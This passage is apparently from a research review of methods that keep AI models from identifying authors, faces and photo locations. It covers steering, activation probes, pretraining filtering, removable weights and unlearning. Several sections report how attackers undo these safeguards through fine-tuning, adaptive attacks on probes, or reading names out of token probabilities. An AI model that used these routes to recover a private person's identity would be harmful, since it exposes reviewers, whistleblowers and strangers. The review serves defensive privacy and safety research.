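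The software first runs the model on the photo and the question, and records the activation at the last token before the answer begins. It projects this activation onto a direction that runs from public to private scenes, and uses two thresholds to sort the photo into one of the three levels. Then, as the model writes its answer, the software adds a vector to the activations if the photo is private or public. For private photos, the vector is the average activation for vague answers minus the average for answers that name a country or city. For public photos, a different vector encourages precise answers. The software makes no adjustment for photos at the middle level.

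The table shows the percentage of photos at the most private level for which each model still gave a country or a more exact location. The last column shows the results when the researchers supplied the correct level for each photo.

| Model | No change | Privacy instructions | Fine-tuning | Steering | Steering, correct level supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.1 | 42.9 | 43.9 | 33.0 | 26.8 |
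| Qwen3.5-4B | 82.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 54.2 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 83.7 | 57.1 | 26.5 | 53.1 | 43.9 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 61.7 | 41.3 | 64.3 | 33.7 | 13.0 |

Steering reduced general ability only slightly. Scores on three tests of image understanding fell by less than 3 percentage points in 11 of 12 comparisons, and by 4.3 points in the other. On one of those tests, InstructBLIP scored 75% with steering but only 44% after fine-tuning. On three of the four models, steering also reduced the number of answers that were vaguer than necessary.

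Steering gave only modest protection, though. The models still revealed too much about a third to a half of the most private photos. This was partly because the sorting software chose the right level for only 61.5% of photos on average, although the models chose correctly for just 44.9% when asked to do it themselves. But even with perfect sorting, Llama revealed too much about 43.9% of the private photos, so the added vector was often too weak.

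The activations seem more useful for judging a photo than for controlling the answer. When the researchers told Qwen3.5-4B in writing which level the software had chosen, the model revealed too much about 33.7% of the private photos, compared with 54.2% with steering. Written instructions also worked better on Llama, but steering worked better on the other two models.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on the California photos from Luo and colleagues' study, after recalculating the directions for those photos. Accuracy rose on all four models, to 44% at best. Always withholding the location would have been right 64% of the time, because 65 of the 101 test photos belonged at the most private level.

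Steering changes how much a model reveals, but the model may still work out the address internally. In that respect, steering is closer to refusal training than to unlearning. The researchers tested small models on ordinary questions and did not report how well the method works against users who try to get around it.

### Probes and the many routes to a name

A developer can also monitor a model's activations without changing them. A probe that detects a forbidden computation can stop the answer or send the exchange to a more careful check. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. This task differs from detecting identification, but resembles it in that harmful requests look much like legitimate ones, in this case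 from people who defend computer systems.

The simplest probe scores each token with a weighted sum of its activations and compares the average score with a threshold. Averaging fails on long inputs. If one suspicious token scores 10 and the rest score zero, the average is 0.1 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.001 in one of 10,000. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest-scoring token or a short window of tokens.

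Their best probes were about as accurate as prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Flash reduced errors further. But probes are less accurate on inputs unlike their training data, and the new designs did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

These probes read the user's request. A stalker and a rescuer may send the same request, so for identification, a probe would be more useful if it could detect that the model had recognised a private person. Fable 5.2's stated confidence was a good predictor of whether it had named the right author, which suggests that its activations contain some signal of recognition. No one appears to have built a probe for that signal.

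Critics of blocking object that a model may have many routes to the same answer, so blocking one leaves the others. It might recognise a reviewer by her spelling, her favourite argument or a remark about her job. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a small example in which the model still had a signal for extracting other letters after researchers disabled the features for a word's first letter. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, add that models store facts across many neurons. Researchers are unlikely to map all the routes soon. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models fully, and Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

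Supporters of probes reply that a probe needs to detect only one route to a name, while a block has to close every route. Suppose three routes are active at once, and a developer has an independent 80% chance of blocking each one and the same chance of detecting it. The chance of blocking all three is 0.8³, or 51%, while the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.2³, or 99%. Detection also doesn't require a full understanding of the model. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons they had picked without any labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than trained classifiers.

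The reply depends on those assumptions. Probes trained on similar examples will tend to miss the same unusual inputs, and a particular text may activate only one route. The routes probably converge just before the model writes the name, so a probe there could cover them all. But that probe would have to distinguish a name the model has worked out from one the user supplied.

Newer tools can detect things that nobody has trained a probe to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed traits that the model could infer from the conversation, such as a user's gender or occupation. A similar description might mention that the model has recognised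 an author, though plausible descriptions can be wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new and that their limits are poorly understood. In a statement published a day later, on 3 December, Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

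## The case for filtering and suppression during pretraining

Refusal training, unlearning and blocks on activations all start with a model that can already identify people. Supporters of intervening during pretraining want to prevent the model from gaining that ability. They argue that no prompt can elicit what a model never learned, but that once pretraining has spread an ability through the weights, engineers cannot cleanly remove it. Lee and colleagues' experiments with Korean fit this view, since a model that behaved almost as if it had never learned the language still relearned it quickly.

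The best evidence comes from four studies published since 2025. All four tested ways to keep knowledge of biology or medicine out of a model, so their evidence about identification is indirect. Their models were also much smaller than commercial ones. The methods range from deleting documents to training a model against their content.

### Deleting documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted to keep the biology that the WMDP test covers out of the training data. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a simple search flagged every document in the corpus that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the total. For the strictest version, the researchers deleted every flagged document. For a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the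 flagged documents in the last stage of pretraining, where developers concentrate high-quality text. This cut the share deleted at that stage from 9% to 5%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original WMDP questions, so the researchers also had the models rate each answer without being shown the others. On this version of the test, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense did not decline overall.

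O'Brien and colleagues tested how long the effects of filtering would last by fine-tuning each model on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining, such as circuit breakers. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled the circuit breakers but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This matters for open-weight models because a company that retrains one for its own purposes could otherwise restore a blocked ability by accident.

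Filtering failed when the question came with the missing information. In a test of 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, the filtered models answered well once they could read the abstract. Circuit breakers stopped models from using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and abstracts together. By analogy, a model that has never learned how particular people write could presumably still compare an anonymous letter with signed ones that a user pastes in.

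O'Brien and colleagues also think that filtering suits some targets better than others. Removing toxic text from pretraining data has not consistently made models harder to misuse. They suggest that a model can be toxic without learning any particular fact, whereas scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. The link between a private person's face and name is precise in the same way, but a sense of prose style is not, since a model can develop it from almost any text.

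### Deleting tokens

A document filter removes much harmless text and can still miss short passages that teach the unwanted subject. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, and biology was the closest subject they wanted to keep. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages.

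The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder to label the medical tokens in a sample of documents. A token counted as medical if at least two medical features were unusually active on it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, so that it could cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They used these labels to train a smaller classifier that needed little enough compute to run on the entire corpus.

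The training loss then becomes

L = −(1/M) Σ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where mᵢ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, and M is the number of tokens that count. With this masking, the model still reads medical words but gets no training in predicting them. In a stricter variant, called removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token in the text, so the model never sees it.

Token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did for the same effect on medicine. To measure how far filtering had set back the largest models, Rathi and Radford estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. It would need a 7,000th of the computing power used to train the model with token removal, and about a 30th of that used for the document-filtered model.

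These ratios are larger than the differences in loss behind them, because loss falls slowly as computing power grows. If loss were proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, for example, a 56% higher medical loss would correspond to a slowdown of 1.56²⁰, or about 7,300 times. The models' answers are easier to interpret. After token filtering, the largest models scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. One filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Scores fell slightly in biology but held up in other subjects.

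The researchers also fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion weights, document filtering took 1.5 times as much text to undo as RMU, masking three times as much, and removal 13 times as much. As models grew, an attacker needed a smaller share of the original training effort to undo any of these safeguards, but the share fell fastest for RMU.

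Developers would rather a model decline questions about a subject it never learned than guess at the answers. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

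They argue that token removal works because a model can easily tell words it has trained on from words it has not. The same mechanism leaves the model bad at finer distinctions. For example, the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removed the names of everyone in captioned photos might therefore find it easy to train the model never to name a face, but hard to train it to make an exception for senators.

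### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Both kinds of filter depend on good labels, because a model learns from any unwanted data the labels miss. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) let the model learn the unwanted subject, but tried to confine that knowledge to weights they could delete afterwards.

Before training begins, the developer reserves a small part of each layer. Text labelled as belonging to the forget domain changes only the reserved weights. When the model trains on text that is clearly safe, the software sets those weights to zero so that the model learns to work without them. Text with uncertain labels trains all the weights in the usual way. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

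Suppose training on a biology article would normally lower one ordinary weight by 0.02 and one reserved weight by 0.05. The software cancels the change to the ordinary weight, so only the reserved weight changes, say from 0.30 to 0.25. Deleting that weight later removes what the model learned from the article.

The method can also catch unlabelled text. Once the reserved weights have specialised in a subject, further text on it tends to change them more than the other weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model of 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The proportion that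 leaked into the ordinary weights also fell as models grew, though the researchers compared only models with 8 million to 64 million weights.

In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. They compared it with two models trained on filtered text. One filter deleted only articles labelled as biology, and a stricter one also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The model with removable weights was worse at biology than either filtered model, but kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model did. It was also about 5% to 6% less efficient at learning everything else.

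Deleting the removable weights was as hard to undo as strict filtering. In both cases, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 85 million after the weaker filter and 13 million after RMU. The whole corpus contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker had to supply a large part of what the developer had withheld.

This method gives a developer two models from one training run, one with the subject and one without. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea with a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With its modules switched on or off, one model could approximate five that would each have needed a separate pretraining run. The results stayed close to those of data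 filtering in models with up to 5 billion weights. Nobody seems to have tried this with authorship, but if it worked, a company could give historians a model that names authors and everyone else one that doesn't.

The masking rule of Shilov and colleagues is not enough by itself after pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied it to a model that had already learned the forbidden material. The model still scored 68% on WMDP after the removable weights were deleted, because the rule does nothing about knowledge that the other weights already hold. The paper's own method adds two mechanisms that help move this knowledge into the removable weights, and a final cleanup that removes what stays behind.

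### Training against the deleted text

The documents that a filter removes can also serve as negative examples. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) deleted the most medical documents from their corpus, up to 20% of its tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the deleted text, which made the model less likely to produce that text. Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model because the loss can rise without limit. During pretraining, ordinary steps follow each ascent step and probably repair much of the damage to other subjects.

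The algorithms that adjust a model's weights scale each step by running averages of earlier steps, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for learning and for suppression. When they used the same averages for both in a model with 113 million weights, its loss on biology papers rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57, and its resistance did not improve.

The table shows their results for models with about 1 billion weights. The three middle columns give the change in loss compared with an unfiltered model. The last column gives the amount of medical text the model needed in fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one.

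| Method | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens to relearn (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the model about 20 times harder to retrain than document filtering alone, though only three times harder in the smallest models, which had 113 million weights. Suppression was also the most selective method. For every 1.00 of loss it added on medical questions, it added 0.14 on biology questions, compared with 0.24 for RMU, 0.33 for token filtering and 0.35 for document filtering.

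In models with 521 million weights, starting the suppression steps 60% of the way through pretraining made relearning 16 times harder than it was after filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for starting them at the beginning. But the late start raised the loss on biology by 1.02, compared with 0.70 for the early start.

Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that, in absolute terms, none of these models resisted fine-tuning for long. One hundred thousand tokens is about the length of one novel, and 2.09 million is perhaps twenty. When the researchers continued fine-tuning beyond that point, the suppressed model also lost its lead over token filtering on medical questions.

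The filters of Shilov and colleagues took 85 million tokens or more to undo, and Glarou and Jaggi's took only 0.10 million, but the two tests set very different targets. Shilov's models had to match one that had trained on Wikipedia's own biology articles. Glarou and Jaggi's had to predict medical papers as well as a model that had learned mostly from web pages, and a little fine-tuning on such papers probably teaches their vocabulary and format quickly. The attackers in Glarou and Jaggi's tests also used whichever learning rate worked fastest. Ratios between methods within one study are therefore more informative than token counts from different studies.

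### Labelling errors and early decisions

Any of these methods can remove the wrong text. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier that O'Brien and colleagues built caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues expect better classifiers to flag fewer harmless documents, but they accept that losing so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests miss.

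Text that the classifier misses also weakens filtering. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting anything even slightly suspicious, but the model then gets worse at everything. With suppression, a mislabelled document can do harm twice, because the model loses it as training material and may also be trained against it.

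The developer also has to choose the forget domain before anyone has seen what the model can do. If the developer misses an ability, or removes something that customers turn out to need, fully fixing the mistake requires another pretraining run.

This objection has less force for an ability that earlier models have shown. Since Opus 4.7 named Kelsey Piper in April 2026, any developer planning a new model has had reason to think about authorship. Some mistakes are also easier to correct than others. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could train filtered material back into a model for trusted customers without starting from scratch. A developer who used removable weights could keep them.

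### What a model learns without the data

Withholding data may only postpone an ability. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on chess games in which the models could read replies to check but were not trained to predict them. A model with 64 million weights put about half of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check, so it had not fully learned the rule. But when there were several legal replies, the one it rated most likely was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. It had learned from the rest of the game what a plausible move looks like.

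When the researchers put the replies back into the loss, their most advanced models reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the data that a new model needs. To check that these models weren't just better at learning in general, the researchers also tried a scrambled rule of equal difficulty, which took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real one. The better a model had become at everything else, the less data it needed to learn the missing skill. Marosi and Antal found the same pattern in models with 7 billion weights, for the capitals of countries and the programming language Rust.

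Their account explains two of Rathi and Radford's findings that seem to conflict. As models improve, the gap between filtered and unfiltered ones widens, but closing it takes a smaller share of the training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) confirmed only the first finding in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They withheld viral proteins from models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering had more effect on the larger models, but these also needed a larger share of their training data to recover. All of the models recovered with modest fine-tuning.

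Researchers also disagree about why filtered models resist fine-tuning. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured came from the numerical form of the weights, not from missing knowledge.

The evidence is thin for stored facts, which are closer to names. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that removing the documents that supported particular facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only three to four percentage points. The small models tested had low accuracy on these facts to begin with, so it could not fall much further.

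How well filtering prevents identification depends largely on whether a model can infer the missing knowledge from other things it learns. General experience of chess helps a model respond to a check, but seeing other people's faces doesn't teach it a particular stranger's name. Hintersdorf and colleagues came close to testing a filter for faces, because the captions they started with used general words instead of names. Their models recognised almost none of the celebrities whose named photos they had left out. The models were small and only had to choose from a list, but this is the best evidence that filtering can prevent identification itself.

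### A filter for authorship

No published study appears to have tested a filter that keeps a model from learning to identify authors, so its likely effects have to be inferred. In a blog post of 1,000 tokens, the byline might take up four tokens, a note about the author 30, and two references to her earlier work eight each. A token filter would remove these 50 tokens, or 5% of the post. Only the token filter seems practical, because a document filter would have to delete the whole post, along with most of the journalism, scholarship and forum discussion on the web.

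On other pages, the filter would have to remove usernames, email signatures, links to personal websites and phrases such as "in my 2019 book". Academic papers are harder to filter because an author's own name may appear in the reference list among dozens of others, and only a phrase such as "as we showed" reveals which name is the author's. Removing every reference would solve this problem, but the model would learn much less about who discovered what.

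Masking the loss on these tokens would not be enough. A byline usually stands at the top of an article, so a model that reads it can use the name to predict everything below. Each word of the article then trains the model to connect that name with that style. Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities could run the connection backwards with Bayes' rule:

p(name | text) ∝ p(text | name) · p(name).

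Suppose a language model's average loss on an unsigned text of 200 tokens is 3.00 nats per token with Anna's name at the top and 3.02 with Ben's. The difference adds up to 4 nats over the whole text, so if both were equally likely authors beforehand, the odds are now e⁴, or about 55 to one, in favour of Anna. Removing names from the pretraining data avoids this problem, because the model is trained on a placeholder where the name was.

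The filter would also have to distinguish authors from people a text only mentions. It should keep Alexander Hamilton's name in an article about his career but remove it from a page that quotes a paragraph of his prose, because that page connects his name with his style. Reviews, interviews and forum replies make the same connection for living writers. A classifier might learn to spot names next to quotations, much as Rathi and Radford's classifier used context to decide whether a "virus" was medical. Deleting every personal name would be simpler, but it would leave the model with almost no information about anyone.

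A filter that caught 98% of names would still miss about ten of a columnist's 500 signed articles, but it would probably miss none of the five signed posts by an occasional writer. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy rises with exposure, so the filter would probably protect occasional writers best. This assumes that its errors are random. A filter that misread one forum's layout might leave every username there in place.

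A developer could add suppression by training the model to assign a lower probability to the correct name whenever it follows an unsigned text. Ideally, this penalty would apply only to the name, so that the model could still learn from the prose. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, suppressing only the medical tokens harmed the models' ability in biology less than suppressing whole documents did, but it also made the models somewhat easier to retrain.

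Filtering personal details out of the training data would not stop a model from learning about style. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (2025) replaced names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders so that systems designed to match texts by the same author had to learn style instead. A developer filtering for privacy would prepare the data in much the same way. The resulting model might be unable to name a stranger from her prose but still be good at judging whether two texts have the same author. The filter would therefore be most useful against someone who has an anonymous text and no idea who wrote it. It would be less useful against an employer who has a whistleblower's letter and a folder of staff emails, because the employer could give the model both to compare.

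## Can the ability be separated from what users need?

Any developer who filters, unlearns or blocks an ability has to specify what the model should lose. That is easier if identification depends on some knowledge or skill that the model needs for little else. Supporters of removal think it does. Supporters of refusals reply that models identify authors and places with ordinary knowledge and reasoning, so removing the ability would also damage abilities people use every day.

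Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, give each side some support. They consider removing specific data, such as one person's records, the most viable use of unlearning. They are much more doubtful about removing broad capabilities, because a model may rebuild what it lost from harmless knowledge it kept. Their examples come from fields such as chemistry and cybersecurity, so it is unclear whether naming an author is more like recalling a record or using a broad capability. Desai and colleagues ran several tests that help answer this question.

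### Topic, citations and style

A model that has learned who works on a subject could name a paper's author from that alone. To measure this effect, the researchers used 34 recent papers on language processing that Pangram classed as human-written. Opus 5.5 named a co-author of 12% of them from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. It gave two names each time, one junior and one senior, and an answer counted as correct if either name matched any co-author. When only the senior name counted, the figures were 9%, 41% and 65%.

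The 53% is a problem for anyone who hopes to remove only a model's sense of style. An editor looking for a referee, or a student looking for a supervisor, needs a model that knows who works on what. The rise to 76% doesn't isolate the effect of style either, because the full text also contains methods, results and citations, and because the researchers changed the question. They asked who wrote the paper only when they gave the model the full text. With the keywords or the abstract, they asked who works on the problem and told the model that they were not asking who wrote the paper. If they had asked who wrote it when they gave the abstract, the gap might have been smaller. The 53% also comes from only 34 papers, so its margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way.

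Topic matters much less in peer review. Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer for 2% of 789 reviews when it was given only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, compared with 28% when it was given the review. Many people could have reviewed any given paper, so most of the model's evidence must come from what the reviewer wrote.

A model can sometimes identify an author from citations. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of the journal reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the others. If a reviewer repeatedly recommends the same person's papers, the model can guess that the reviewer wrote them. Editing the model's ability to recognize writing style would not prevent this, because the model only has to know who wrote the papers, and few users would accept a model that didn't know that.

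The gap between 80% and 17% exaggerates the effect of citations, though. Pangram classed about half of the reviews without self-citations as AI-written, compared with a fifth of the reviews with self-citations, and models rarely name the right person for AI-written reviews. Gemini 4 Argon named the reviewer for 76% of reviews with self-citations and 12.5% of those without, but excluding AI-written reviews raises the second figure to 25%. The models are probably also more familiar with reviewers who have papers to cite.

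The researchers tested the effect of style by having Argon rewrite each text twice, with instructions to hide the author's style and keep the content. The table shows the percentage of authors that two models named before and after the rewriting. The figures for after are averages over the two rewrites.

| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
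| Contributed private reviews | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Journal reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |

After rewriting, Opus 5.5 lost more than 60% of its correct answers on the private reviews, but only about a tenth on papers. If a developer could remove just the model's sensitivity to style, about six in ten of its correct answers would probably remain, judging by the Reddit figures. Well-known writers would gain even less protection. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 32 of the 34 stories by writers it rated very familiar, and still identified an average of 27.5 after rewriting.

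Paraphrasing is only a rough stand-in for removal. A rewrite may keep some of the author's habits and lose some of the content, such as a revealing remark about a job. It may also make the text look AI-written, and a model could then refuse more often to name the author, for reasons unrelated to style.

### Imitation and AI detection

The information that lets a model identify a writer can also help it imitate them. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and had it write two comments in the style of each, then had the same model guess who had written them. There were 166 accounts that the model both rated as familiar and could identify from real comments. It attributed at least one imitation to the right account for 74 of these (45%), compared with 4% of the familiar accounts it could not identify and none of the accounts that were neither familiar nor identifiable.

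If recognition and imitation draw on the same stored information, removing it would make impersonation harder and the model less useful to an editor who wants to match a columnist's voice. But the test doesn't establish that the two abilities share anything in the weights. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, no human readers took part, and the model may have copied an account's favourite subjects rather than its prose. Unlearning might also affect the two abilities differently, as it did in tests by Sun and colleagues for naming a person from a fact and stating the fact from the name.

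A sense of style also helps models detect AI writing. In another test, five models were given 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 AI models, and had to name the company whose model wrote each one. Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20% of those from eight other companies. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) lists academic misconduct and distillation among the reasons to identify which model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues' three best detectors, for example, attributed at least 89% of the texts from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude, which fits reports that both companies had distilled Anthropic's models.

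An edit that weakened a model's ability to recognise style could therefore make it worse at detecting AI writing. But there are some signs that detecting AI writing and identifying human authors can be separated. GPT-6.1 Sol named the right company for only 59% of the texts from the three big developers, compared with 97.5% for Argon, yet it named more of the stories' human authors (23% against 19%). A single shared skill would not produce that pattern by itself. Sol answered "OpenAI" for most texts, whoever had written them, so its low score may reflect a bias towards that answer more than an inability to tell the texts apart. Losing the ability would also matter less than it seems, because specialised programs such as Pangram can detect AI writing too.

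### Authors

Identifying a text's author requires a sense of style, knowledge of who works on what and who holds which views, and a stored link between a person's way of writing and their name. Anyone who edits text with a model relies on its sense of style, and anyone looking for an expert relies on its knowledge of the field. The link between style and name is the best candidate for deletion, since its main honest use is attributing unsigned historical texts.

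Deleting only that link would protect reviewers much better than authors. A model could still guess who wrote many papers from their subject, as it did from titles and abstracts, but subject alone led it to only 2% of reviewers. Confidential reviewers also need the protection more, since most papers are eventually signed. A model could probably still identify more than 2% of reviewers, because a review also contains its writer's opinions, which the paper's subject reveals little about. For example, the *Nature Sustainability* reviewer's specialised argument and his remark about his field would still point to a few specialists, even if the model could no longer use his spelling and phrasing to choose among them.

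Removing only the link between a style and an author's name assumes that the model stores that link separately from its general knowledge of style, which nobody has shown. Stropkay and colleagues found traces of an author in content words, function words and grammar. A developer might be able to remove the link to the name and leave the model able to recognize these features. But to stop the model from matching anonymous texts to signed ones, the developer would have to remove its ability to recognize the features too, which would make it a poor editor.

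### Places

A developer would find it much harder to isolate the knowledge a model uses to locate an everyday photo. For *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), three top GeoGuessr players, including the reigning world champion, explained how they located 500 Street View scenes. They most often cited infrastructure, such as poles and bollards, followed by plants and buildings. For example, short bollards with a reflector and a black cap suggest Austria or a country of the former Yugoslavia. Some clues came from Street View itself, such as camera quality. A developer could remove knowledge of these clues without harming anyone, but they don't appear in people's own photos.

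Removing any one kind of clue would probably achieve little, because a scene usually contains several sets of clues that would each be enough to locate it. The researchers scored how closely two experts' explanations of the same scene agreed, from 0 to 100, and the average was only 57, yet each expert named the right country at least 90% of the time. To make a model fail, a developer would have to remove a great deal of knowledge about roads, plants, buildings and languages.

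The models' own explanations complicate this. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 91% of scenes, but its explanations scored only 43 against the experts'. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the right country for 69% and scored 29. A language model that was given the location but not the photo scored 18 with invented clues. Talreja and colleagues observed that models tend to reach a conclusion first and then justify it. A model may therefore be relying partly on an overall impression of a place that it can't put into words, and that impression might be easier to remove than general knowledge of plants and signs. Poor explanations are weak evidence for this, though, since people also recognise places without being able to say how. The models in the study are also at least about a year old.

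Users can supply some of the missing knowledge themselves. Yang and Deng (2026), in *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models*, turned experts' reasoning into short written rules and gave these to a model while it worked. They report promising accuracy without any extra training. Models can also look things up. A model that reads a shop's name and searches for its address needs hardly any stored geography. In *Where on Earth?* (2025), web access improved results on a street-level task by an average of 6.5% in relative terms.

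Landmarks are the clearest example of a stored link between a picture and a place, but they are also what people most want a model to recognise. Links to particular houses and residential streets would be better to remove, if models have them. For other photos, limiting the precision of the answer, as Chen and colleagues tried to do with steering, makes more sense than removing the knowledge behind it.

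### Faces

Recognising faces comes closest to being an ability that developers could remove without taking away what users need. According to *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024), a model answers a question about someone in a photo by first working out who the person is and then retrieving facts about them. If a developer removed only the first step, users could still ask about the person by name. Models can also be useful without this step. The InternVL3.5 models in *VLMs Need Words*, for example, recognise common shapes but few celebrities.

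Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, looked for the part of a model that stores such information. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on invented people and asked it, for example, where the person in a photo lived. Then they swapped in a photo of someone else, which made the model answer incorrectly. They restored the original activations in one component at a time to see which components made the answer correct again. The most effective were in layers 7 to 12 of the language model's 32 layers, in the blocks that process each token separately. When the question used a name and no photo, the most effective were in layers 0 to 5.

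To check that these blocks store the information and don't just pass it on, the researchers copied their weights into a model that had never learned about the invented people. This had about 80% of the effect of copying the attention weights, which move information between tokens, as well. The researchers also compared the weights that mattered for facts about a person with those that mattered for describing the person's hair or clothes. The overlap was smallest in the same kind of block and largest in the image network and the component that connects it to the language model.

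Ko and colleagues then applied NPO only to the layers they had found and trained the model to keep its earlier answers about hair, clothes and background. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Version | People to forget | Other invented people |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| NPO on the whole language model | 60.0 | 73.5 |
| NPO on the chosen layers | 50.0 | 76.8 |
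| NPO on the chosen layers, with training on appearance | 36.0 | 74.9 |

The targeted version forgot more and did slightly less damage. The training on appearance also helped the model describe the people it had forgotten. In tests on LLaVA, leaving out this training lowered accuracy on questions about their appearance by up to 7 percentage points at the same level of forgetting. A blind user who wants to know what someone is wearing would notice that difference, even though it would not show up in a test of general knowledge.

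The ability may be harder to separate for real people than these results suggest. The researchers had added all the knowledge by fine-tuning, which may have determined where in the model it was stored. CLIP can name celebrities without a chat model, so much of the link between their faces and names may be in the image network, where Ko and colleagues found the most overlap with ordinary vision. Also, their questions were about facts such as a person's home or job, and a model that answers those wrongly may still know the name. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested naming directly in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*. They tried to make a model forget three real celebrities while checking its accuracy on seven others and on general tests of image understanding.

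### Public figures and private people

Most people would want a model to recognise the prime minister in a news photo but not a stranger on a train. A model has to identify a person before it can apply that rule. This is an argument for refusals, because a model that can't recognise anyone can't make exceptions for politicians. But the stranger's name then has to stay in the model, where a carefully worded prompt might extract it.

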